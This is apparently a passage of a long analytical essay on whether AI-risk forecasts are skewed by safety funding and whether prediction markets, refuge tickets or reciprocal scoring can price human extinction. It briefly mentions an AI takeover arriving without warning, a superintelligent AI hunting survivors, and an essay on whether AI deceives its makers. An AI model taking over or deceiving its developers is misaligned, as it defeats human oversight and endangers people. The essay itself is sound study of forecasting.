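In the one comparison where the questions are fairly close, safety-funded researchers expect transformative AI only slightly sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. The institute asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave the top two levels a combined probability of 35% on average, and superforecasters gave them 31.5%. Those levels roughly match the definition of transformative AI. Cotra's 2022 forecast, made while she worked for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, works out to about 40% by the end of 2040.

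A small difference in definition could easily explain this gap of 5 to 9 points. Cotra's forecast is also four years old, and the panel has raised its estimates since 2025, so a current forecast from her might be further from the panel's.

People who fund or do safety work give higher extinction estimates than the benchmarks, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The FTX Future Fund's 15% is 14 points above the Metaculus median but only 2 points above the mean, and the fund counted more outcomes as a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's 80% is far above both. His estimate has no deadline, but that could explain the difference only if even a Metaculus forecast with a distant deadline were wildly wrong. He does disagree with other forecasters, though possibly for reasons unrelated to money.

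Superforecasters have given the lowest estimates of AI risk. Their 1% for extinction from all causes equals the Metaculus median, which is some evidence that the experts' 6% was too high. But both groups were making forecasts that nobody will ever score, and the superforecasters' poor forecast about the mathematics olympiad suggests that they underestimated how capable AI would become.

Company leaders mostly expect powerful AI sooner than everyone else. Karger and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. One exception is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own AI company. In late 2025, according to The Information, he expected AI that can learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. Much of that range is later than the Metaculus median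 for general AI.

Some of the leaders' shorter-term forecasts have already failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026. Four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. Five hand-picked predictions are a small sample, and bold ones with short deadlines can be graded first. The list doesn't include the superforecasters' estimate of a 2.3% chance for that medal.

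The evidence on company leaders is about when AGI will arrive. An executive who tells investors that it's coming by 2028 may be exaggerating, but that doesn't show whether she also plays down the danger. To test that, we would need her estimate of the chance of extinction by a given date, and none of the company forecasts compared here includes one.

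## Can a prediction market put a price on human extinction?

A contract that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its owner, who will be dead when it pays. A selfish trader should therefore bid zero for it, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 60%. A "no" contract, which pays a dollar if humanity survives, is as useful to her as a dollar in the bank, because she can spend either one only if humanity survives. She should therefore pay almost a dollar for it even if she expects everyone to die. The market price could imply that the chance of extinction is zero even when traders think extinction is likely, much as bond yields can stay low when investors see no use for their winnings.

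### What the winnings would buy

If a disaster leaves survivors, the price can carry some information, but it still needn't equal the probability. Let *p* be the price of a "yes" contract and *q* the probability that traders give the event. As before, *m* is the value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with its value otherwise. A dollar spent on "yes" buys 1/p contracts, which are worth qm/p on average. A dollar spent on "no" is worth (1 − q)/(1 − p). Traders shift money from one side to the other until these are equal, which gives:

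**p/(1 − p) = m × q/(1 − q)**

The formula assumes that traders agree about *q* and lose nothing by waiting for their money. If *m* is 1, the price equals the probability. When γ is 1, an AI boom that makes everyone twice as rich has an *m* of 0.5, and a contract on a 30% chance of it sells for only about 18 cents. A disaster that halves the traders' incomes has an *m* of 2, and a contract on a 2% chance of it sells for about 4 cents because it also serves as insurance.

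Suppose an exchange offers a broader version of the earlier 3-cent contract. The new contract pays if AI kills at least a million people, up to and including everyone. The table shows what traders might believe if it also trades at 3 cents.

| Value of a dollar if the disaster happens (m) | What traders expect | Probability behind a 3-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | To be dead in nine out of ten such disasters | 24% |
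| 0.5 | To be dead in half of them | 6% |
| 1 | To survive with the same income | 3% |
| 2 | To survive with half their income | 1.5% |

The researcher's 10% is well inside this range. Her estimate would match the traders' beliefs exactly if they expected to be dead in 72% of these disasters and no poorer in the rest.

### Four years is a long time to wait

A delay before settlement usually raises the price of a contract on an unlikely event. Suppose an event certainly won't happen, the contract settles in four years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" contract will pay a dollar at settlement, which is worth 1/1.04⁴ today, or about 85 cents. Anyone who pays more than that would earn more in a savings account. A "yes" and a "no" together cost a dollar, so a trader who wants to push "yes" down to 10 cents has to pay 90 cents for "no". Traders won't do that, so "yes" can stay near 15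 cents even though no sensible person expects the event.

Somebody still has to buy "yes" at that price, perhaps a gambler or a campaigner. In a market on extinction, selfish traders would pay 85 cents for "no" and nothing for "yes". Since a "yes" and a "no" together cost a dollar, they wouldn't trade, and the market would have no price.

Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on the stakes. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on the market value of open positions if the account averages at least $250, and can change the rate at any time. Polymarket pays 4%, but in March 2026 it paid this only on a short list of contracts about elections, political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and on none about AI.

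If money earns 4% elsewhere, a trader who receives Kalshi's interest gives up only half a percentage point a year. Over four years, that cuts the 15-cent distortion to about 2 cents, though the distortion grows over longer periods.

| Years until the contract pays | Highest "yes" price on an impossible event, no interest | The same with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 cents | 2 cents |
| 14 | 42 cents | 7 cents |
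| 24 | 61 cents | 11 cents |
| 74 | 95 cents | 30 cents |

A contract on a disaster by 2050 could therefore trade at 11 cents even if traders think the disaster is impossible. That price is higher than the researcher's 10% estimate.

These are upper limits, and prices may stay well below them. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each trader saw a different sample of evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%, and could put money into savings or shares instead of the market's contracts. When the wait was two years instead of four days, the final price missed the true probability by an extra 0.72 percentage points on average, compared with the roughly 6 points a standard model had predicted. Paying interest on contracts removed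 83% of this extra error and increased the portion of their wealth that traders held in contracts from 17% to 62%.

The error was probably small because delay discourages buyers of both "yes" and "no". Delay lets a wrong price persist, but something else has to cause the error. Maresca's markets had no gamblers or campaigners, and after a trial run Maresca also left out cautious traders because they rarely took part. A real market on AI catastrophe, by contrast, might attract many people who care more about sending a message than making money.

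### Long-dated prices on a real exchange

Real traders have made larger errors. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) examined more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were biased further towards 50 cents when a contract had more than 100 days left.

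Page and Clemen attribute this to the two sides having to tie up different amounts of money. Suppose traders want an extra 10% for waiting, and "yes" costs 20 cents. A buyer of "yes" wants 22 cents back on average, so she buys only if she thinks the chance is above 22%. A buyer of "no" puts up 80 cents and wants 88 back, so she buys only if she thinks the chance is below 12%. Traders who put the chance between 12% and 20% think the price is too high but stay out, while those who think it is too low stay out only if they put the chance between 20% and 22%. Because more of the sceptics stay out, the price tends to rise.

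At 5 cents, a buyer of "no" would need to get back more than a dollar, but the contract never pays more than a dollar. In this example, nobody motivated by profit would bet against an event priced below about 9 cents, and most estimates of extinction risk fall in that range. People on Intrade did trade at such prices, and those prices looked fairly accurate. Page and Clemen admit that their model can't explain this, and suspect that the traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a signal through the price.

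They also found that the bias remained even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. One possible reason is that good traders want to reuse their money. Someone who makes 2% on each trade can earn about 10% from five trades in a year, but not if a single contract ties up the money for that year. This is a reason to doubt that Kalshi's 3.5% interest works as well on real traders as interest did on Maresca's simulated ones. None of the Intrade markets lasted two years, so nobody knows how accurate a price for 2050 would be.

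*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) is more encouraging. It found that the Iowa Electronic Markets predicted American presidential elections better than polls did, even at longer horizons. But the Iowa contracts were about each candidate's share of the vote, which is rarely far from half, so a bias towards the middle would do little harm to those forecasts.

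Surprisingly, low volume had no significant effect on how well Intrade's prices matched the outcomes. Page and Clemen had excluded markets with fewer than five trades, so this doesn't mean that a handful of bets is enough for an accurate price. Prices in a thin market may still jump about or go stale, and they may be cheaper to manipulate. But thin trading doesn't push prices consistently in one direction, so nobody can correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points.

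### When traders disagree

The analysis so far assumes that all traders hold the same belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) examines what can be inferred from a price when their beliefs differ. It assumes that traders have limited budgets and care only about their average winnings, so each bets their whole budget on the side they think is underpriced.

Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Ninety think the chance of a disaster is 1%, and ten think it is 50%. Together, the ten put $1,000 on "yes" and the ninety put $9,000 on "no". The $10,000 pays for 10,000 pairs of contracts, so "yes" costs 10 cents, but the average belief is only 5.9%. If the ten worried traders thought the chance was 12% instead of 50%, they would still bet everything, and "yes" would still cost 10 cents, but the average belief would be 2.1%.

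In Manski's model the price is the share of money held by people who think the chance is higher than the price. It doesn't depend on how much higher. With equal budgets, the average belief can be anywhere in this range:

**p² to 2p − p²**

If a contract trades at 3 cents, traders' average probability estimate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5.9%. The price is the midpoint of that range, so Manski's argument doesn't show that prices are too high or too low.

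Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that prices are usually close to the average belief under more realistic assumptions. Few people would stake everything they own on a disaster they consider 50% likely. If traders instead bet to make their wealth grow as fast as possible, someone who thinks the probability is *q* when the price is *p* stakes a fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of their money on "yes". In the example, the ten worried traders stake about 47% of their money and the price settles at 5.9 cents, exactly matching the average belief.

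*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), an early reply on the blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper something of a red herring, because supporters of prediction markets had claimed that prices predict events well, not that they equal average opinion. This is a good defence for elections, where we can check the predictions. No such record can exist for extinction, so the case for trusting the price depends on the link between prices and beliefs that Manski questioned.

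### Can the distortions cancel out?

The distortions work in different directions. Extinction and a boom that makes everyone rich lower the price, delay and the demand for insurance raise it, and disagreement can do either. We can't simply subtract them out, because only the effect of delay is easy to estimate, and even that estimate is just an upper limit. A 3-cent contract that pays in 2040 could reflect traders who think the event is impossible, because delay alone can support a price of up to 7 cents. If *m* is 0.1, the same price could reflect traders who see a 24% chance. To choose between these readings, we'd have to ask the traders what they believe, which would leave little need for the price.

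### Paying the pessimist first

Some proposals try to avoid the payoff problem by paying the pessimist while she can still spend the money. In the best-known example, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay double if the world survives to 2030. Under the written terms, Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", and his heirs may have to pay.

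The bet does reward truth, since Yudkowsky keeps $100 if he's right, but it reveals very little about what either man believes. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending for any reason. The economist Scott Sumner called it just a loan, and asked whether he'd have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. No bank loan would be repaid after extinction, so someone who expects extinction should prefer to borrow from any bank that charges less than 5.5%. A sceptic should prefer the bet to government bonds at 2%, since the bonds would also be worthless after extinction. Neither comparison depends on how likely extinction is.

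Yudkowsky played down the bet, writing in the comments that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. He said he kept losing bets while Caplan kept winning them, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

Turning such bets into a market would also be hard, because strangers need some assurance of repayment. An exchange could demand a deposit, but a pessimist who has to deposit $200 can't enjoy the $100 she receives. Caplan lent to a man he knew by reputation, and Bet On It records that nobody else tried to make the same bet until 2026.

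### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson proposed trading an asset that would stay valuable until shortly before extinction. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagined a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. People would trade tickets for a place there during a particular period, and the tickets would become more expensive as a disaster looked more likely.

The price of a shelter ticket would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore paired each shelter with a basic hotel that offers similar comforts but little protection. The number of hotel tickets it takes to buy one shelter ticket would measure the danger. He estimated that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at under $14,000 per person per year.

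Suppose a week in the hotel costs $500, and a buyer would pay $1 million to survive a disaster that would otherwise kill her. If the shelter would save her in half of all disasters, a 0.1% chance of a disaster that week makes the shelter worth an extra $500. A shelter ticket would then cost as much as two hotel tickets. But the ratio would be the same if the chance were 0.2% and the shelter worked only a quarter of the time.

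Shelter tickets reward accurate judgement, because people who judge the danger correctly are more likely to survive. They would be most useful for comparing policies. Hanson suggested tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain programme, and others that are valid only if it doesn't. If the ratio is lower with the programme, speculators think the programme makes people safer. Their doubts about the shelter affect both ratios about equally, so they have little effect on the comparison.

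For AI, the main problem is that a shelter that could protect people from an engineered virus might not protect them from a superintelligent AI trying to find them. If nobody expects the shelter to help, its tickets cost the same as the hotel's, however likely extinction is. A commenter on Hanson's first proposal also predicted that those in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson accepts that ticket sales wouldn't pay for the shelters, so somebody would have to subsidise the market.

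### Bets on warning signs

An exchange could avoid the problem of dead winners by offering contracts on events that come before a catastrophe, such as an AI causing a thousand deaths. The traders would survive to collect, and a contract with a short deadline would suffer little from delay. These bets reward truth about the warning, but the step from the warning to extinction remains a matter of opinion:

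**chance of extinction = chance of a warning × chance of extinction after it + chance of extinction without a warning**

If the market gives a 20% chance of a warning, and researchers put the chance of extinction after one anywhere between 1% and 50%, the chance of a warning followed by extinction is between 0.2% and 10%. The market price doesn't narrow the researchers' disagreement. It also doesn't cover a takeover that happens without warning.

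*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* adds that people are irrational about such risks and that a market can do little to correct them. Traders get few chances to learn from rare events. If the true chance of a warning is 1% a year, ten years will pass without one 90% of the time. If it's 5%, that still happens 60% of the time, so a trader who is wrong by a factor of five could go a decade without finding out.

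*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Such a bet can pay out before extinction, but a bettor wins by predicting future bettors' opinion, even if that opinion is badly wrong.

### Forecasters who predict one another

*Reciprocal scoring* scores forecasts without needing an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say, and score them on how close they come. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce accurate answers because, if each team expects the others to aim for the truth, it has reason to do the same.

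Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes became known. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it produces accurate forecasts of extinction, because forecasters may share a mistake that no outcome will correct.

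The method rewards agreement. Suppose a forecaster has found strong evidence that the risk is 10%, but she knows that the other team will say 1%. If her penalty is the squared distance between the two answers, she loses 81 points by saying 10% and none by saying 1%. She scores better if she keeps the evidence to herself, unless she can persuade the other team first. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but think even this could save a very large number of lives on average.

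Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to make agreement depend on information. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report the market ends with some fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, the market lasts ten reports on average, and nobody knows in advance who will be last. The market then pays all but a few of them according to how close they came to the final forecast. If a forecaster reports *p* and the final forecast is *f*, her score is:

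**f × ln(p) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)**

A forecaster's score is highest when her forecast, *p*, equals the final forecast, *f*. Suppose she believes the risk is 10% and expects the last forecaster to know everything she knows and more. The extra information might move the final forecast to 19% or to 1%, but if she thought it would raise the forecast on average, she should already have raised her own. Her best prediction of the final forecast is therefore her own estimate of 10%. Unlike reciprocal scoring between two isolated teams, this method gives her a reason to reveal new evidence, provided the people after her understand it and report honestly.

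*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that a self-resolving market isn't a market in the usual sense. An ordinary market that settled on its own closing price would be a bubble, because a contract would be worth only what traders expected others to pay. The review describes a prediction market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices instead of the results. But the traders had expected to be paid on the results, so their success doesn't show that a self-resolving market would work.

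Srinivasan and colleagues' method rewards honest forecasts only if the late forecasters are better informed and have no reason to distort their answers. Suppose most of them work for a safety funder and habitually say 10%, while an early forecaster with no such ties believes 2%. She earns the most by saying 10%, so the final estimate keeps the funding bias that the market was meant to reveal.

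## Are traders and platforms free of the incentives they are meant to check?

A benchmark can't reveal a bias that it shares with the estimate we want to check. Suppose a funded researcher would have said 3% if nobody with a stake had ever paid her, but says 10%. Next to a neutral benchmark of 3%, she is 7 points too high. If the forecasters behind the benchmark take money from the same donor, or simply move in the same circles, they might say 8% where they would otherwise have said 3%. Then only 2 points of her bias remain visible:

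**visible bias = researcher's bias − benchmark's bias**

The opposite bias makes her estimate look less accurate than it is. If traders own AI shares and understate the danger by 2 points, the benchmark falls to 1% and her estimate looks 9 points too high.

### Who pays for the platforms?

Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors to AI safety research, has also given tens of millions of dollars to forecasting. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) lists a $5.5 million grant to help with planning in areas such as "mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* list further grants of $3 million and $2.75 million. Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from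 advanced AI also gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments between people and language models and, in an early contract, paid it $100,000 for work on the future of machine learning. The five payments total about $11.9 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute has received even more. Open Philanthropy gave it $6.3 million over three years, partly to "reduce existential risk", and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records another $10.08 million. Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme paid a further $1.07 million to set up a panel of AI experts. A separate prize of $75,000 in 2023 brings the total to about $17.5 million.

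The grant that funded the panel weakens what seemed the fairest comparison between safety-funded researchers and a benchmark. Cotra's forecast for transformative AI by 2040 was only 5 to 9 percentage points above the panel's. But Cotra worked for the foundation when she made the forecast, and the foundation's AI programme paid for the panel. The two might agree because both are roughly right or because both are biased in the same direction.

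The two budgets have since become less separate. Coefficient Giving announced in February 2026, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, that it was winding down its dedicated forecasting fund. The fund closed on 30 March, and Coefficient Giving now makes its main forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

Manifold's early money came from similar donors. The co-founder who writes as akrolsmir recalls that in March 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered to invest $250,000, and another $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount elsewhere. The fund, whose 15% estimate of AI catastrophe was far above Metaculus' 1%, also gave $500,000 for markets that pay out to charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) recommended $1.24 million for Manifold, $3.25 million for the team that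 became METR and $1.1 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, financed that round. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe near 80%, was one of six people advising on it.

Another early backer seems to have cared mostly about the team. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), the grant's evaluator called Manifold's programmers plausibly the strongest software team in effective altruism, not counting people who work on AI safety or earn money to donate. By June, the evaluator was "more confused" about what the grant had achieved.

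None of these donors submits the forecasts, but a donor could still influence which questions a platform asks, how it words them, whom it recruits and which average it displays. The mean of Metaculus' forecasts of extinction risk has been about 13 times the median. Metaculus displays the median, although the mean would be more likely to please a donor who is alarmed about AI.

Some commercial backers of real-money exchanges also have a stake in AI companies. The venture capital firm Sequoia, for instance, has invested in both Kalshi and OpenAI. An exchange's owners can't simply set prices, but exchanges earn fees on trading, so they have more reason to list football matches than well-designed questions about AI in 2050.

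### Paying for the opposite answer

Open Philanthropy has also rewarded people for arguing that its own forecasts are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's essay, which argues that markets reject short timelines, was one of two winners of a $50,000 first prize, out of 135 submissions (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). The foundation hosts a copy on its website. All $225,000 of the prize money came from the AI risk programme (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023). Other winning entries argued that AI is unlikely to deceive its makers by default and that one way of training it is probably safe.

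The Forecasting Research Institute won its $75,000 prize for the persuasion tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. The foundation hadn't paid for the tournament specifically. It recommended the first $6.3 million for the institute about two months after the forecasting ended, so the much larger funding came after the very low estimate.

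This is good evidence that a low risk estimate doesn't disqualify anyone from the foundation's support. It is weaker evidence about ordinary grants, because the contest asked for challenges to the foundation's views. Schukraft later said this was why the winners were more sceptical than the foundation, and that the entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". A sceptic who wins a prize can still struggle to get a salary renewed every two years by people who think the danger is large.

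### Who answers the questions?

Forecasters may share the safety community's beliefs even if no donor has paid them. In the persuasion tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also gave higher estimates of AI risk, but the meetups may not be the cause, since people who were already worried about AI had more reason to attend one.

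Differences in who chooses to answer can bias a benchmark even when everyone is honest. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who could answer a question about extinction, 100 think the risk is 20% and 900 think it is 1%. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second answer, the platform gets 50 high forecasts and 45 low ones. Its median is 20% and its mean is 11%, while the whole group has a median of 1% and a mean of 2.9%. The Metaculus median for extinction is 1%, so nothing this extreme has happened there. The median date for general AI could be more vulnerable to this bias, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to forecast it.

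Reading the same material has a similar effect. The tournament gave its participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and the median AI expert ended up at 3%. The organisers also found that members of the public gave a median extinction risk of either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on the question's wording and the example numbers shown. Experts are probably harder to sway, but anyone guessing a tiny probability is likely to look for a number to start from.

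Manifold's users have unusual opinions even on topics where nobody has anything to gain. *Survey Results Pt. 4*, by plasmabloggin, reports their answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which you can take the first of two boxes or both. A very reliable machine has already predicted your choice, and has put $1 million in the first box only if it predicted you would leave the second. Slightly more professional philosophers favour taking both boxes than taking one. Of the Manifold respondents, 129 would take one box, 13 would take both and 11 were undecided. One-boxing is the usual answer on LessWrong, the main website of the rationalist movement, which has worried about AI for nearly two decades. Nine respondents expected a superintelligence or some other technology to resurrect them after death, and eight expected heaven or hell.

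The survey's roughly 150 volunteers are not a representative sample of Manifold's users, and their views on Newcomb's problem don't make them wrong about AI. But the survey does show how closely a group can agree without being paid to. If every safety donor stopped funding forecasting, the same people would probably give much the same answers.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, discusses whether the shared beliefs are mistaken. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. On nuclear war, however, specialists gave a 0.5% chance of extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.07%. That ratio of about seven is close to the ratio of about eight for AI, so something other than AI safety money may explain most of the difference.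 Specialists may know more, or people may choose to study whatever frightens them. There were only about ten nuclear experts, though, so this comparison could easily be a fluke.

Results so far don't suggest that the experts exaggerated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four tests of AI ability, including the mathematics olympiad. Experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. AI improved faster than both groups expected, and the experts, who had more ties to effective altruism, were closer. But the Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on all 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The experts could therefore have been more accurate about AI's abilities and still have overestimated the chance that it kills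 everyone.

### Investors with a stake in AI

Someone who owns AI shares can still bet honestly on AI. Suppose a woman owns $500,000 of chipmaker shares and thinks a contract priced at 40 cents has a 30% chance of paying. She expects to make money by selling the contract and lose money by buying it, and her shares add the same amount to her wealth either way. Wishful thinking could affect her estimate, but the bet gives her a reason to resist it.

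Her shares distort the bet in two situations. In the first, the bet can raise the value of the shares, which would make her a manipulator. In the second, a dollar is worth more to her in one outcome than in the other, which gives her a reason to use the bet for *hedging*.

Suppose she also has $100,000 in cash, and thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster that she would survive but that would make her shares worthless. The disaster would leave her one sixth as rich, so with γ at 1 a dollar would be worth six times as much to her. The earlier formula for contract prices implies that she would pay up to 5.7 cents for the first contract on the disaster, although she expects it to pay only 1 cent on average. If other traders keep the price at 1 cent, she can insure herself completely by spending $5,000 on 500,000 contracts, which leaves her with $595,000 whether or not the disaster happens.

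That would be a large order on today's exchanges. Pew Research Center studied 11,989 Polymarket accounts over six weeks in May and June 2026 and found that the typical user made 46 trades, averaging $6.50 each. Her insurance would cost the same as 770 trades of that size. A speculator who agreed with her that the chance was 1% could sell to her at 5.7 cents, but would expect to earn only about 5% on money tied up until the contract settled.

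Hedging doesn't always make AI look more dangerous. The same woman might double her wealth if OpenAI announced AGI. An extra dollar would then be worth half as much to her, so she would rather sell a contract that pays out on that announcement than buy one, and her trades would make AGI look further away. A programmer who expected to lose his job if AGI arrived would rather buy the contract, which would make AGI look closer. Interest rates are distorted in the same way, since they also give more weight to futures in which people are poorer.

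Professional managers have a different incentive. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of a share index, and a manager's clients compare her returns with that index every year. She fears a crash and sells all her AI shares. If AI shares then rise by 40% and the others don't move, she ends the year about 12 points behind and may lose her clients. If she keeps the shares and they crash, her competitors lose money too. So she keeps them, and we can't tell from her portfolio what she believes.

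Her caution changes the price only if too few other investors are free to act on their beliefs. Even then, it can keep prices too low as well as too high, because if she thought AI shares were far too cheap, she would be almost as reluctant to hold much more of them than the index does. Comparing managers with an index also slows the correction of mistakes in interest rates, since a bond manager who bet against 30-year bonds for a decade would probably lose her job long before she could be proved right.

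Some of the largest buyers of long-term bonds buy them for reasons unrelated to forecasting. British pension funds owe pensions that rise with inflation, so they buy inflation-linked government bonds to match what they owe. Chow and colleagues mention a 50-year bond that Britain sold in autumn 2021 at a real interest rate of −2.4%. At that rate, lenders get back only about 30% of their money's purchasing power. Under the Ramsey rule, a rate that low would mean that people expected to become steadily poorer for half a century. A much more likely explanation is that pension funds needed the bonds. Their buying lowers *r* and makes investors look less worried about AI than they are.

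### Trading on a company's secrets

Staff at AI companies know about new models and announcements before the public does, and they can profit from that knowledge on prediction markets. In December 2025, a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon reportedly made about $1 million in a day by betting on which names would top Google's list of the year's searches. The account had already done well betting on when Google would release one of its Gemini models, and other traders suspected its owner had access to Google's data.

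Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI said its rules forbid staff from using such information for personal gain. The data company Unusual Whales had found other suspicious bets on OpenAI's plans. In the two days before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome.

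American commodities law already forbids trading on confidential information misused in breach of a duty. In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, drew attention to this rule by publicising two cases, neither involving AI, in which Kalshi had punished its users. One user was a political candidate who had bet on his own campaign, and the other worked for a popular YouTube channel.

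Insider trading is unfair to the people on the other side of the bet, but it usually moves the price towards the truth, even when the truth contradicts the employer's public message. If executives announced that AGI was a year away while their engineers privately expected it to take ten, the engineers could make money by betting against the announced date.

The unfairness can reduce accuracy later by driving other traders away. Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying $1, and a dealer offers to buy or sell it. One trader in ten is an insider who knows whether it will pay, and the other nine guess at random. When someone wants to buy, the chance that the contract will pay is 10% × 1 + 90% × 0.5 = 55%. The dealer therefore has to charge 55 cents to break even, and by the same reasoning can pay sellers only 45. If three traders in ten are insiders, the dealer charges 65 cents and pays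 35. Trading then often isn't worth the cost for an outsider with useful but imperfect knowledge.

Insiders may also be able to decide the outcome. Kalshi's AGI contract depends on OpenAI's own announcement, so a senior employee there who owned enough contracts would have a reason to argue for announcing AGI early.

Inside information probably matters less for estimates of extinction than for forecasts of release dates. A worker at an AI company may know next month's test results, but nobody has confidential information that settles whether AI will kill everyone by 2050. Rules against insider trading therefore keep some of the best-informed traders out of a market on release dates. In a market on extinction, the same rules would mostly exclude people who have relevant expertise but also large stakes in AI shares.

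### Can someone buy a price?

A donor or company that wanted to change the public's view of AI risk could try to move a prediction market's price by trading in it. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that such attempts can make prices more accurate. In their model, one trader wants to push the price towards a target that the others don't know. If the others expect her to add 5 cents on average, they allow for that in their own bids, and her average target has no effect. But they can't tell how far she will actually push, so the price is sometimes badly wrong. More people then study the question, because those who have studied it can profit by correcting the price.

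Field experiments have produced conflicting results on how long deliberate price shifts last. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made large planned bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential election, and prices soon returned close to their earlier levels. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, published in 2025, pushing prices at random in 817 markets. The effect faded somewhat but was still visible 60 days later. It faded more in markets with more traders and more trading, and where people could compare the price with an outside probability.

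Manifold uses play money, so its traders had less reason to correct the prices than traders with real money at stake. But questions about AI look more like Rasooly and Rozzi's easy targets than like a presidential election. They often have few traders (44 on one of Manifold's questions about explosive growth), and there is no good outside probability to compare their prices with. The corrective force in Hanson and Oprea's model is even weaker for questions about extinction, because traders may not find the answer by studying the question and may never be paid if they are right.

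Exaggerating a small risk also costs less than hiding one. Suppose informed traders think a disaster by 2040 has a 3% chance, and a campaigner wants to keep the contract at 10 cents. If sceptics stake $1 million on "no" at 90 cents each, she has to buy about 1.1 million "yes" contracts for $111,000. The sceptics expect to earn 7 cents on every 90 cents staked, or roughly 0.5% a year until 2040, so most won't make the trade.

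Now suppose informed traders think the chance is 10%, and an AI company wants to keep the price at 3 cents. If worried traders stake $100,000 on "yes", the company has to put up $3.2 million for the matching "no" contracts. It would get that money back with a profit if the disaster didn't happen. But as long as the worried traders would survive the disaster and be able to collect, their expected payout is more than three times their stake, so more of them would keep entering the market.

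Forecasting platforms are open to a different kind of pressure because entering a forecast is free. To move a median, a campaigner would need to recruit many real people or create many fake accounts, and recruits are hard to distinguish from people who joined out of ordinary enthusiasm.

The last column below matters most when checking a researcher's estimate, because a distortion with the same cause as her own bias can hide that bias. A distortion unrelated to her funding adds error to the comparison.

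| Source of partiality | Likely direction | Size, if known | Independent of the bias being tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety donors' money for platforms | Towards higher risk, if it has any effect | About $11.9 million to Metaculus and $17.5 million to the Forecasting Research Institute; effect on forecasts unknown | **No**, if the researcher has the same donors |
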